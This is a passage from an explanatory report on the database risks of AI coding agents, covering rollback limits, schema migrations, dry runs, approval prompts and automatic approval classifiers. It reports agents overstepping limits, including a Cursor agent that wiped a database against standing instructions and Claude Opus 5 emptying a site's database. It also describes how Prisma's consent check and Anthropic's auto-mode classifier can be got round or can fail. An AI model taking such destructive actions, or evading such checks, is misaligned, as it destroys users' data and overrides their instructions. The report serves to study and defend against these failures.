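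Opening a transaction first doesn't always make the last two commands reversible. MySQL commits both automatically, according to Oracle's documentation, while PostgreSQL can roll them back like other changes. Yugabyte's database uses PostgreSQL's dialect of SQL, but `TRUNCATE` is not transactional in it, so Yugabyte warns users not to run the command inside a longer transaction.

`UPDATE` leaves the most data in place, but its mistakes can be the hardest to notice. A dropped table causes errors in every program that needs it, whereas a wrong but plausible delivery charge on an order causes none, and the shop may keep using that charge for weeks.

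### Deletions that spread to other tables

If every order must belong to an existing customer, a database usually blocks the deletion of a customer who still has orders. But its designers can choose a cascade instead, so that deleting the customer also deletes the orders and perhaps their payments. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7` may then remove hundreds of rows, although PostgreSQL's reply counts only the customer row. An agent that relies on that reply will miss the other deletions.

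Until recently, MySQL's log had the same gap. Oracle explains that InnoDB carried out the cascade internally, so a log of changed rows contained the deleted customer but not the orders. Replaying the log still works, because the receiving server performs the cascade again, but reversing it would bring back the customer without the orders. Since MySQL 9.6, which came out in January according to InfoQ (2026), the log includes the cascaded deletions by default. Servers on earlier versions, including 8.4, still omit them.

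### Damage found too late

Backups and archived logs take up space, so most organisations delete them after a set period. If the shop keeps them for seven days and an accountant finds the wrong delivery charges after 20 days, every remaining backup contains the wrong charges. A replica that lags by at most 24 hours would contain them too.

Keeping a few older copies outside the normal cycle, such as one a month, gives a team more time to notice a mistake. AWS recommends taking a final snapshot when deleting a database, even if the customer keeps the automated backups, because those backups still expire and the snapshot does not. An old copy without the later log is less useful than full point-in-time recovery, but it would still hold the correct charges for orders that existed at the time.

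### Effects outside the database

Restoring a database does not recall an email or return a payment. If the shop charged 500 customers the wrong delivery fee between 14:00 and 14:45, it has to refund or bill them separately, which is a compensating action.

Restoring a database can also create new mismatches with outside records. If the shop restores its database to its state at 13:59, the payment company still has a record of charging the 900 customers who ordered later, but the shop has lost its record of what they bought. Outside records can also help with recovery, as they did for PocketOS's customers.

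Restoring a database may not restore the files it refers to, because many databases store only a file's location. If an agent deletes customers' invoices along with the rows that list them, restoring the database brings back the list but not the invoices. At IMVU, the content was still on disk, but the service could not find it without the database. PostgreSQL's log does not cover the server's configuration files, so those need a separate backup.

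### Recoverable is not the same as recovered

Data can be recovered if a good copy exists and somebody can get to it. Even then, the organisation may lose recent work or spend a day offline. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both got their data back, but it took roughly a day or more.

Undoing a change is sometimes difficult because more than one copy of the data is good. *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database* describes a 2018 GitHub outage in which two MySQL servers had both accepted changes as the main server. Engineers spent 24 hours reconciling them. The paper's author, Mashraki, builds a tool for managing database changes and uses the case to promote it, but the problem is the same as with the shop's 300 orders.

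Mashraki also recalls GitLab's accident in 2017, after which the company discovered that none of its five backup methods had worked. A backup can fail unnoticed because nobody needs it until something else has gone wrong. For example, PostgreSQL runs a script to copy each finished log file to the archive, and reuses the file's space once the script reports success. According to PostgreSQL's manual, one version of the standard copying command can report success when it has copied nothing because a file of that name already exists. The archive then lacks part of the log, and a recovery can't get past the gap.

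An untested backup is therefore weak evidence that the data is recoverable, and even weaker evidence of how long recovery will take. A green tick in a console usually means only that the backup job finished. A team that restores a backup to a spare server every week and replays the log will usually find a gap like this within days, and will learn roughly how long a real recovery would take.

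## Why do schema migrations resist rollback?

Restoring lost data is easier when the table still has the same columns, but a schema migration changes the columns and often converts the data in them. Developers cannot always follow the textbook advice to settle the schema before adding any data because, as *Baseline* (2025) points out, the need for a change often arises only once there is data to convert.

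### How a migration tool works

Flyway, made by Redgate, is a typical migration tool. Developers write each schema change as a numbered script and keep the scripts with the program's code. A schema history table in the database records which scripts have run. The command `flyway migrate` runs, in order, the scripts that have not yet run. If one fails, Flyway does not run the later ones, according to Redgate's *Migration transaction handling*.

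For each script, a developer can also write a reverse script, often called a down or undo migration. In an example from Redgate's *Undo migrations*, the forward script creates a table of cars, adds a driving licence column to the table of owners, and inserts one car brand. The reverse script deletes the brand, then drops the column and the table.

If someone runs the reverse script straight away, it restores the old database exactly, because the new table and column are still empty. If they run it a month later, it deletes every car and licence number people have entered since. Redgate warns that undo scripts work less well for data than for structure.

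### Why 20 can't become 19.99 again

Suppose a shop stores the amount of each order with two decimals, and an agent changes the column to whole numbers. In PostgreSQL, the forward and reverse scripts might be:

```sql
-- forward
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN amount TYPE integer;

-- reverse
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN amount TYPE numeric(10,2);
```

Both commands succeed, but the reverse script does not bring back the cents:

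| Original amount | After the forward script | After the reverse script |
|---|---|---|
| 19.99 | 20 | 20.00 |
| 20.40 | 20 | 20.00 |
| 35.00 | 35 | 35.00 |

The column has its old type again, so a tool that compares schemas finds nothing wrong.

No better reverse script exists, because the conversion is many-to-one. All 100 amounts from 19.50 to 20.49 become 20. To restore a first order of 19.99 and a second of 20.40, a reverse function would have to return both amounts for the input 20, but a function gives only one output for each input.

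Many ordinary migrations discard information that a reverse script cannot restore. Examples include shortening long text, replacing a time with a date, and merging two order statuses into one. Tests can easily miss this loss. If a migration converts amounts to whole numbers, its reverse script appears to work perfectly when every amount in the test database is already whole or the table is empty.

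### Dropped columns and newer rows

Dropping a column discards all its values, and the reverse script can only add an empty column with the same name. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* documentation, the drop also removes any indexes and table constraints that involve the column. With the `CASCADE` option, it also removes dependent objects outside the table, such as views. A complete reverse script has to re-create all of these objects.

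Undoing an addition can also destroy data. Prisma 8, the current version of the database tool from the July 2026 incident, has no separate reverse scripts, so a developer rolls back by planning a new migration to an earlier schema. In an example from Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery*, the new migration drops a `displayName` column that an earlier one added. Prisma warns that this permanently deletes whatever users have stored in the column, and advises copying the data elsewhere first if anyone needs it.

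Rows written after a migration may have no place in the old schema. *Baseline* gives the example of a table of orders that repeats the customer's name and address on every row. The migration moves these details into a new table of customers that each order refers to. If 200 people open accounts the next day without buying anything, a reverse script would have to discard them or invent orders, because the old schema can't hold a customer who has no order. Mashraki argues that once the production database holds data written under the new schema, the reverse script no longer leads to a state the team can return to.

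### Old and new programs at the same time

A new version of a program rarely replaces the old one everywhere at once. Some servers may run the old version for several minutes, and customers' phones may run it for months. If the migration has already dropped a column that the old version reads, those copies start to fail. Reinstalling the old version everywhere, the usual remedy for a faulty release, would spread the failure to the updated copies.

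Rolling back the schema along with the code is awkward too. Mashraki notes that returning to an earlier version of the code also removes the reverse scripts for later migrations, because developers wrote them after that version.

Redgate suggests keeping the database compatible with every version of the program in use, so that a team can roll back the program without changing the database. This usually means spreading one change over several releases.

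### Locks that halt a live table

A migration can do harm without losing any data. Unless its manual says otherwise, PostgreSQL takes an `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` lock for each form of `ALTER TABLE`, which makes every other read and write of the table wait. How long they wait depends partly on whether PostgreSQL has to rewrite the table:

- Dropping a column changes only the table's description, but it still blocks the table while it runs, according to Bytebase, which makes database tools.
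- Raising a text column's limit from 50 to 100 characters needs no rewrite.
- Changing a column from `int` to `bigint`, a larger kind of whole number, always rewrites the whole table, according to Crunchy Data.

Mashraki, whose company sells a tool that checks for such problems, describes two scenarios. In one, an agent adds a rule that every user must have a different email address. The tests pass on a development database with 40 users. In production, PostgreSQL takes 90 seconds to build an index for the rule, and nobody can log in during that time.

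In the other scenario, an agent adds the status `on_hold` to a MySQL table of orders. It puts the new status in the middle of the list of allowed values to keep the statuses in the order they occur. MySQL stores each status as a position in that list, so it has to copy the whole table. The table takes up 600 GB of a 1 TB disk, so after an hour the copy fills the disk and the server stops accepting writes. Adding the status at the end would have been instant, though a few queries would have needed changes.

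A reverse script cannot recover the lost 90 seconds. In the MySQL case, reversing a completed migration would require another long copy, and someone would have to choose a different status for every order already on hold.

### Structural changes inside a transaction

PostgreSQL can roll back a `DROP TABLE` because it stores table definitions in system tables that follow the same transaction rules as ordinary tables, and it deletes the dropped table's files only after the commit. SQLite, a small database engine, stores table definitions and data together in one file, so `ROLLBACK` undoes any `CREATE TABLE` or `DROP TABLE` in the transaction along with the data changes, according to DbSchema.

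MySQL and MariaDB commit any open transaction before they run a command that changes the database's structure. Older versions of MySQL kept table definitions in files outside transactional storage, so a rollback could not restore them. MySQL has since moved the definitions into transactional storage, and a single structural command now either takes full effect or has none, even if the server crashes. But MySQL's *Atomic Data Definition Statement Support* stresses that this does not make the command part of a larger transaction. MySQL still runs most of these commands in their own special transactions and has to commit the open one first.

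The early commit also makes earlier changes in the transaction permanent. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, demonstrated this in MySQL in 2007. He opened a transaction, inserted a row, created a table and rolled back. MySQL reported that the rollback was OK, but the row and the table were still there. The current manuals describe the same behaviour. In MariaDB, the earlier changes become permanent even if the structural command fails, according to *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit*.

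An agent could easily lose data while trying to test a clean-up safely. Suppose it opens a transaction, deletes some old rows, drops a column, looks at the result and rolls back. In PostgreSQL, the rollback undoes both changes. In MySQL, dropping the column also commits the deletion, so neither change can be rolled back. `ROLLBACK` returns success in both cases.

### When a migration fails halfway

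If the seventh of ten commands in a migration fails, PostgreSQL can normally undo the first six because Flyway runs the script in one transaction. A few PostgreSQL commands can't run inside a transaction, so a migration that uses them lacks this protection. In MySQL, any structural changes made by the first six commands remain.

If a migration of ten commands fails partway, the reverse script doesn't help, because it assumes that all ten succeeded. It might first try to drop a column that the tenth command never added, and fail too. Redgate's *Rollbacks, Undos and Undonts* explains that an undo script must start from a known version, and a half-finished migration leaves the database between versions. Flyway marks the migration as failed, and somebody may have to repair the tables by hand and remove the failed entry from the history.

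The alternative to rollback is to restore a backup or rebuild the database. Redgate's *Dealing with Failed SQL Migrations in MariaDB or MySQL* reports that a rebuild in production has taken up to 24 hours.

### When the history and the schema disagree

Migration tools rely on their record of what has run, but people can change a database without them. Suppose an engineer fixes an outage by adding a column by hand. The history table still shows version 41, but the live schema no longer matches it, which engineers call drift. Script 42 will then fail if it tries to add the same column, and the outage may return if somebody removes the column because no script accounts for it.

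Prisma 8 stores a marker in the database to record which version of the schema it matches. A manual change doesn't update the marker, so the next migration still starts. It skips steps that the database already reflects, and stops if one of its checks fails. The team then has to decide whether to undo the manual change or add it to the official schema.

Several agents working in parallel can create a similar problem before anything reaches production. Mashraki describes two sessions that each add a migration to the same starting version. Git can merge their code without a conflict, but both migrations are written to run immediately after that version.

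### What the agent can't see

The files an agent edits show how the schema developed, but not what is in production now. In the amount example, the agent sees a column definition, some code, and perhaps a test database with a few round numbers. It doesn't see how many real orders have cents, how busy the table is, or which other programs read it.

Some of this is easy to find out if the agent has read access to production. One query can count the amounts that would change:

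```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE amount <> round(amount);
```

But the query can't show that a tax report in another team's code needs the exact amounts. Mashraki considers this the harder problem. A tool can usually recognise a destructive command from its text, but whether anything still reads a column depends on live traffic and on which versions of each program are running.

Human developers have many of the same blind spots, though an experienced one may remember the tax report or know that the orders table is very large. Mashraki believes agents already know the safe ways to change a large table but use the blocking command anyway. He has no measurements to support this, but it fits with Ji and colleagues' finding that mentioning production hardly affected how often agents acted.

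### Development commands that empty databases

Some tools have commands for starting again, which are useful on a developer's own machine. According to skills.sh's *prisma-cli-migrate-reset*, an instruction file for agents, `prisma migrate reset` does four things:

1. It drops the database, or deletes all its tables and data.
2. It creates the database again.
3. It runs every migration from the beginning.
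4. It runs a script that adds starting data, if the project has one.

This repair wastes only a few seconds on a laptop with made-up customer data, but in production it deletes the real customer records while leaving the schema correct. An agent that checks only the schema afterwards would conclude that the repair had worked.

Another command, `prisma db push`, changes a database to match the schema in the code without using migrations. If this would delete data, the user has to add `--accept-data-loss`. Adding `--force-reset` empties the database first. Prisma intends the command for prototypes and tests, but an agent might use it as a quick way to update production.

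*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, admits that older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever a database was in a state they couldn't manage. In June 2025, a developer named Bila, working without an AI agent, was trying to add a migration when Prisma warned of drift and suggested a reset. Bila went ahead by mistake, despite a warning that all data would be lost, and lost more than 180 research protocols from production.

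Agents have made the same choice. In July 2025, a user of Cursor complained in *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB* that the agent had reset a whole database and rerun all its migrations. The agent was trying to fix an apparent error in the schema, but the error was in the code. The user had given the agent standing instructions against such actions, and said this was the second time it had happened.

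The next month, Prisma added a check for agents. If its command-line tool detects that Cursor, Claude Code or another well-known agent has requested a forced reset, it blocks the command and instructs the agent to explain the danger and ask the user. Once the user agrees, the agent records the consent in a variable and runs the command again. This gives a careful agent a reason to stop, but the agent sets the variable itself, so the check depends on the agent reporting the user's answer truthfully.

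### What Prisma 8 removed

Madden's post appeared on 30 July 2026, two days after Claude Opus 5 emptied a website's database through Prisma's shadow database feature. It argues that better warnings are not enough and that tools should remove the dangerous commands. It is a vendor's account of its own product, and it offers no test of whether agents lose less data with Prisma 8. The changes themselves are specific enough to assess:

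| Earlier danger | Change in Prisma 8 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A reset command empties the database | There is no reset command | An agent with the database's credentials can send `DROP TABLE` directly |
| A forced push accepts any loss of data | The new command, `db update`, lists each destructive step, and the user accepts only that list | An agent can accept the list itself |
| Prisma empties whatever database the settings name as the shadow database | Prisma plans migrations by comparing two versions of the schema, without a database | Projects that stay on Prisma 7 can still use a shadow database |
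| A migration runs on the wrong database | A migration refuses to start unless the database is at the expected version | Staging and production may be at the same version |

Madden acknowledges the risk from direct access. The risk in the last row comes from how the check works. Madden writes that the check stops a migration when the settings contain the wrong address, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. Staging and production could well be at the same version just before a release, and the check would not stop the migration then.

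Removing the shadow database is the clearest improvement, because it eliminates the mechanism that destroyed data in July. The rest of Prisma 8 is less strict than the post suggests. Its planning command prompts for confirmation before writing a migration that would drop a column, and labels the destructive steps. But `db migrate`, which applies finished migrations, runs those steps without another prompt, so users should read each migration first, according to the manual. None of these changes would help the shop recover the cents it lost.

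### How reliable are migrations that models write?

I know of no study that measures how often agents lose data in routine schema migrations. Two studies of larger conversions provide some evidence about the mistakes models make and how people catch them.

*AptMQL-Bench* (Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic, 2026) compares three methods of moving 21 databases from SQLite to MongoDB, which stores data as nested documents instead of tables. One method copied each table across unchanged, which lost no data but made queries slow. Another used a fixed program that placed each row inside the row it referred to. It could not convert six of the databases, and it silently dropped rows in seven others, including 25.9% of the rows in one. The program's rules, not a language model, caused these losses.

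Nguyen and colleagues' method used coding agents such as Claude Code to design the new structure and write the conversion scripts. All 21 databases ended up complete, but only after a person checked them repeatedly. When a table had many fields, the agents often missed a few because of unexpected values, mismatched types or oversight, though Nguyen and colleagues do not report a rate.

They caught omissions by running matching queries on the old and new databases and comparing the answers. The agents wrote these queries from their own design, so the queries could not reveal a column that the design had left out. A separate script therefore searched the new database for the values from every column in the original. For a subset of 11 databases, the reviewer estimated that the design and checks took about 27 minutes of human time per database.

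The original databases stayed intact throughout, so the team could correct a script and run it again. A team can't do this when a migration changes a live table in place.

The other study tested whether an agent's own checks can be trusted. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 216 pieces of code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent accepted a translation if it passed every check available in a PostgreSQL test database. The researchers then compared the results with those from a real Oracle database. In a later stage of the same project, people raised the number of correct translations to 167 of 224.

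| | Before a set of fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the agent | 93 | 114 |
| Accepted, but wrong or impossible to verify | 9 | 25 |
| Demonstrably correct, including some the agent had rejected | 98 | 108 |

After the fixes, 22% of the accepted translations were wrong or unverifiable, up from 10%. Most of the additional ones had never run before, because they depended on other code that had failed. The agent counted 21 more successes, but only 10 more translations were demonstrably correct.

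Some of the errors would have been hard to notice in use. One accepted translation updated a row that Oracle would have left unchanged. Another called the wrong procedure and finished without an error where Oracle would have reported one.

Much of this code was more complicated than a routine migration, so the 22% is not an estimate of how often an agent's schema changes fail. But one correction in the project involved the same kind of data loss as in the amount column. Oracle's `DATE` type includes the time of day and PostgreSQL's does not, so if the translation keeps the name `DATE`, 09:15 and 17:40 on the same day become the same value. The researchers had to teach the agent to use `TIMESTAMP` instead.

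## What do dry runs and human review catch, and what do they miss?

A dry run shows or rehearses what a command would do without applying it to the live system. In the rounded amounts example, counting the orders with cents would have been a dry run. Dry runs differ in what they test, and a person or program still has to judge whether the result is what the user wanted.

### A count that comes back too high

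Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up the test accounts in a production database, and expects about 200 of them. The agent finds a column that records how each customer joined, and writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE signup_source LIKE '%test%';
```

Before running this, it counts the rows that the same condition matches:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE signup_source LIKE '%test%';
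```

The answer is 48,210. Another query, which groups these rows by source, shows why:

| `signup_source` | Rows |
|---|---|
| contest | 48,010 |
| test | 200 |

The percent signs allow any text before and after "test", so the pattern also matches everyone who joined through a prize contest. With `signup_source = 'test'`, the count falls to 200.

The count exposed the mistake only because the developer expected a different number. An agent with no expected number might take 48,210 as a sign that the clean-up was overdue. Even a count of 200 would not prove the command right, because a bad condition can match 200 of the wrong customers. Looking at some of the rows helps catch this. The count also leaves out any orders that a cascade would delete along with the customers.

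### Query plans and rolled-back transactions

In PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN` prints a query plan, which lists the steps the database would take to carry out a command and estimates the number of rows involved. Ideally, the estimate is close to the number of rows the command would return, update or delete, according to Crunchy Data's *Using EXPLAIN*. But PostgreSQL calculates it from stored statistics instead of counting rows. The estimate might show that a `DELETE` would remove tens of thousands of rows rather than hundreds, but it can't confirm an exact count such as 200.

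Adding `ANALYZE` to an `EXPLAIN` command makes it dangerous because PostgreSQL then executes the statement to time it, so a `DELETE` removes rows. To get the timings without the effects, PostgreSQL's manual advises opening a transaction first and rolling it back afterwards.

The same method can rehearse the clean-up itself:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE signup_source = 'test';
-- inspect the result
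ROLLBACK;
```

Running the deletion in a transaction gives the exact number of deleted customers. Before rolling back, the agent can also check how many orders the deletion removed. If a schema rule forbids the deletion, the error usually appears during this run too.

However, this rehearsal takes place on the live system. The deleted rows stay locked until the transaction ends, so anyone who tries to update one of those accounts has to wait. A rehearsed `ALTER TABLE` can block a whole table. An agent that leaves the transaction open while waiting for a person's approval may hold those locks for hours. A deletion can also set off a trigger, which is code the database runs automatically after a change. If the trigger calls another service to send a farewell email, `ROLLBACK` can't recall the email.

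The rehearsal can also make the change permanent. MySQL commits most structural changes even if the agent meant to roll them back. In either database, a harness that opens a new connection for each tool call would send `BEGIN` on one connection and the `DELETE` on another, where it commits immediately. The whole rehearsal has to go through one connection.

### Plans that describe the wrong world

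Terraform's plans are another kind of dry run. By default, `terraform apply` makes a fresh plan and asks the user to confirm it, according to *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* by HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform.

A Terraform plan depends on the state file. In an example from HashiCorp's tutorial, the state is empty and the plan reads "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", which is correct for a new project. If the resources already exist but somebody has lost the state file, the plan still shows 0 to change and 0 to destroy, because Terraform has no record of those resources. At DataTalks.Club, the only warning was the unexpectedly large number of resources to add.

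### Checks that only read the script

A static check examines a script without running it. For example, the migration tool Atlas's `atlas migrate lint` command flags destructive changes, according to the blog post *Codex CLI and Database Migrations*. Such checks are quick, and a team can run them automatically on every migration. But they can't show whether a tax report still reads a dropped column.

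*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a static check on 9,930 shell commands. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking the syntax and whether the program existed caught half the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from checking the options, because the programs' help texts were incomplete.

These are good results for catching malformed commands, but a well-formed command can still be harmful. The `DELETE` that matches 48,210 customers has valid syntax and would pass.

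### A full run on a copy

A team can also run a migration from start to finish on a copy of the database, but what this catches depends on the data in the copy. Suppose a migration requires every customer to have a different email address. It will succeed on a copy that is empty or filled with tidy invented data, but fail in production if two customers share an address.

Copying a large production database used to be slow, but some newer systems can create a branch instead. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently of its parent while sharing as much unchanged data as possible. An agent can run a migration on a branch and, if it fails, discard the branch and try again. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, which offers branching for PostgreSQL, agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50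 times as many rollbacks as people did.

Creating database branches for an agent that explores hundreds of alternatives strains current systems. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many took seconds or minutes to create a branch, and that Neon needed 43 times more storage in workloads with many schema changes. But a team rehearsing one migration can easily wait a minute.

Running a change on a branch of production data is the best way to test for the problems in the previous section. The test would show that 19.99 had become 20, and roughly how long a table takes to rewrite. But the branch has no customer traffic, so a lock that would stop production for 90 seconds could go unnoticed there. The test also leaves out old versions of the program that are still running elsewhere. A branch contains real customers' data, so it needs much the same protection as production.

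### Changes between the rehearsal and the real run

A dry run shows the state of the system only at the moment it runs. If the agent counts 200 test accounts at 10:00 and the developer approves the deletion at 15:00, a salesperson may have turned one of them into a paying customer's account in between.

Terraform lets a user save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, and it can detect some changes made in between. Each version of the state file has a serial number, which rises with every change, and an identifier for the series it belongs to. Terraform stores both with the plan and compares them with the latest state before applying it, as the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains. HashiCorp's hosted service discards a saved plan if the state changes before anyone confirms it. These checks miss changes that somebody makes to the real infrastructure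 without Terraform, because those changes don't alter the state file.

For a `DELETE`, the safest approach is to make the check part of the real run. A script can open a transaction, delete the accounts, and commit only if the number deleted is 200. It can also delete only the accounts on the list the reviewer saw, and repeat the original condition to skip any account that has since become real.

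Another of Althoubi's experiments compared coding tools that edit a file by line number with tools that quote the text they want to replace. When the file had shifted by a single line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the text failed cleanly when it didn't match. Similarly, a command that includes what the reviewer expects to find can fail cleanly if its target doesn't match.

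### When the agent reads its own plan

In the test-account example, the agent wrote the condition, ran the count and read the result. If it had mistaken contest entrants for test accounts, the same mistake could have led it to accept the count of 48,210.

Agents catch some of their own mistakes when they can see the effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed them. In the other three, the agent thought the changes served its goal.

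Wu, Chen and colleagues tested the same file system on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. The agent undid changes in 66 runs, three of which ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. So the agent usually repaired damage it recognised, but it missed about a third of the cases.

The Caper system has a separate model decide whether to keep the effects of an agent's command. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there, and holds back the output. The separate model then receives the user's request, the history, the command and a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

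In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The command looks harmless, but in this project it also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic approval allowed the command. When Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, the approving model blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

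The same approving model judged the 102 dangerous tasks with different information. It also judged 102 "safe twins", which had the same request and command but a harmless tool:

| What the approving model had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

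Predicting a command's effects prevented at least as much harm as testing it in a dry run. The main advantage of the dry run was that it helped the model let harmless commands through. This matters because people tend to switch off a check that constantly raises false alarms.

Restoring the snapshot reverses only changes inside the isolated workspace, so this method would not protect a production database that the agent reaches over a network. A team could run the command on a database branch instead, but would then have to run it again in production, where the data may have changed.

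### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic published better evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

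The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own databases would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, its automatic alternative to these prompts. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the testers had equally little at stake at the start.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

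Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions much more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not, perhaps partly because they used agents differently.

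In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to database and production settings. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs makes developers more careful, but a diff does give a reviewer something to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products offer much less, typically the raw command on a single line. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read and dispute proposals they can understand.

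Letting users write rules in advance may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent. One group could set each kind of action, such as deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. "Never" would have blocked them, but it would also have blocked the deletions that people wanted.

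### Automatic approval

Anthropic addresses fatigue with auto mode, in which a model, instead of the user, decides which actions to allow. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them.

The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no result and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about that action and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user.

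Anthropic's engineering post gives error rates for the two stages:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Because there were only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up test accounts" could cause the same error, since it permits deleting test accounts but not 48,210 customers.

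The classifier in that post reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent's explanations could not lead it to a bad decision. But this also means that a count of 48,210 in a command's results would not reach it. Anthropic has since given it some facts about the system, such as whether a Git command would discard unsaved work.

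In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to just 943. Wu, Chen and colleagues got a much worse result on their tasks with hidden side effects, where 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode. The two findings are compatible because the testers' prompts contained visibly dangerous text, whereas in the hidden tasks the harm was in a tool that the command ran. Auto mode is probably better than a tired person at reading commands, but neither can judge effects that don't appear in the text.

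Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Models propose, code verifies, people decide

A program can also test each proposal before a person reviews it. *Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for loading scientific data into PostgreSQL. The models receive summaries of the source files and propose a schema, but have no access to the database. A program applies 39 types of check to each proposal, sends failures back for repair, and carries out only what passes. A person approves the schema before the program creates any tables, and approves the load before it inserts any rows.

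One study's data covered 151 people in seven files, each of which numbered its subjects from 1. A model proposed identifying people by that number alone, and the program rejected the proposal because the numbers repeated across files. Without that check, a loader that kept one row per number would have finished without an error, but it would have kept only 30 people and attached most of the samples to the wrong person.

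In 20 runs on four biomedical datasets, nine first proposals failed at least one check. The pipeline repaired eight automatically, and a reviewer fixed the ninth with a one-line edit. The researchers then loaded each dataset once. Of the 45.1 million values, 18 were set aside with a reason, all of them spreadsheet errors, and the rest were in the database. In a separate test with nine planted errors, the pipeline set aside or recorded all nine. Model calls cost less than $0.50 per dataset.

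"Every failure caught" means every failure that one of the 39 checks covers. No check covers where descriptive columns belong, and their placement varied between runs. Rankothge and colleagues did not test an ordinary coding agent on the same files, so we don't know how much better the pipeline did than such an agent would have. They also acted as the reviewers and approved nearly everything unchanged, so we can learn much more from the results about the checks than about human review.

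This division of work would still suit the test accounts. The agent would propose a condition for selecting them and estimate that it matches about 200 rows. A program would count the actual matches and stop at 48,210, without relying on anyone to notice the number in a prompt.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The three features that Ji and colleagues varied in their requests (action, object and environment) match the facts that a US government standard requires for deciding whether to allow access. A reviewer needs the same facts, and for a database also the number of rows and whether anyone can reverse the change. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that prompts make reversibility clearer. For the faulty clean-up, a useful request might show:

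| | Test-account example |
|---|---|
| Target | Delete customers whose source contains "test": 48,010 from "contest" and 200 from "test" |
| Environment | Production |
| Row count | 48,210 customers, against about 200 expected, plus 97,400 of their orders |
| Reversibility | Permanent after the commit; newest restorable copy is from 02:00 today |

The harness should get these values from the database and the backup system. If the agent writes them, it may repeat its own mistake. At PocketOS, a prompt that the agent had filled in might well have named staging as the environment.

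A request this detailed takes a minute to read, so reviewers would soon be fatigued again if the harness produced one for every command. Queries that only read data can usually run without such a request. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

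## Do restricted permissions limit the damage?

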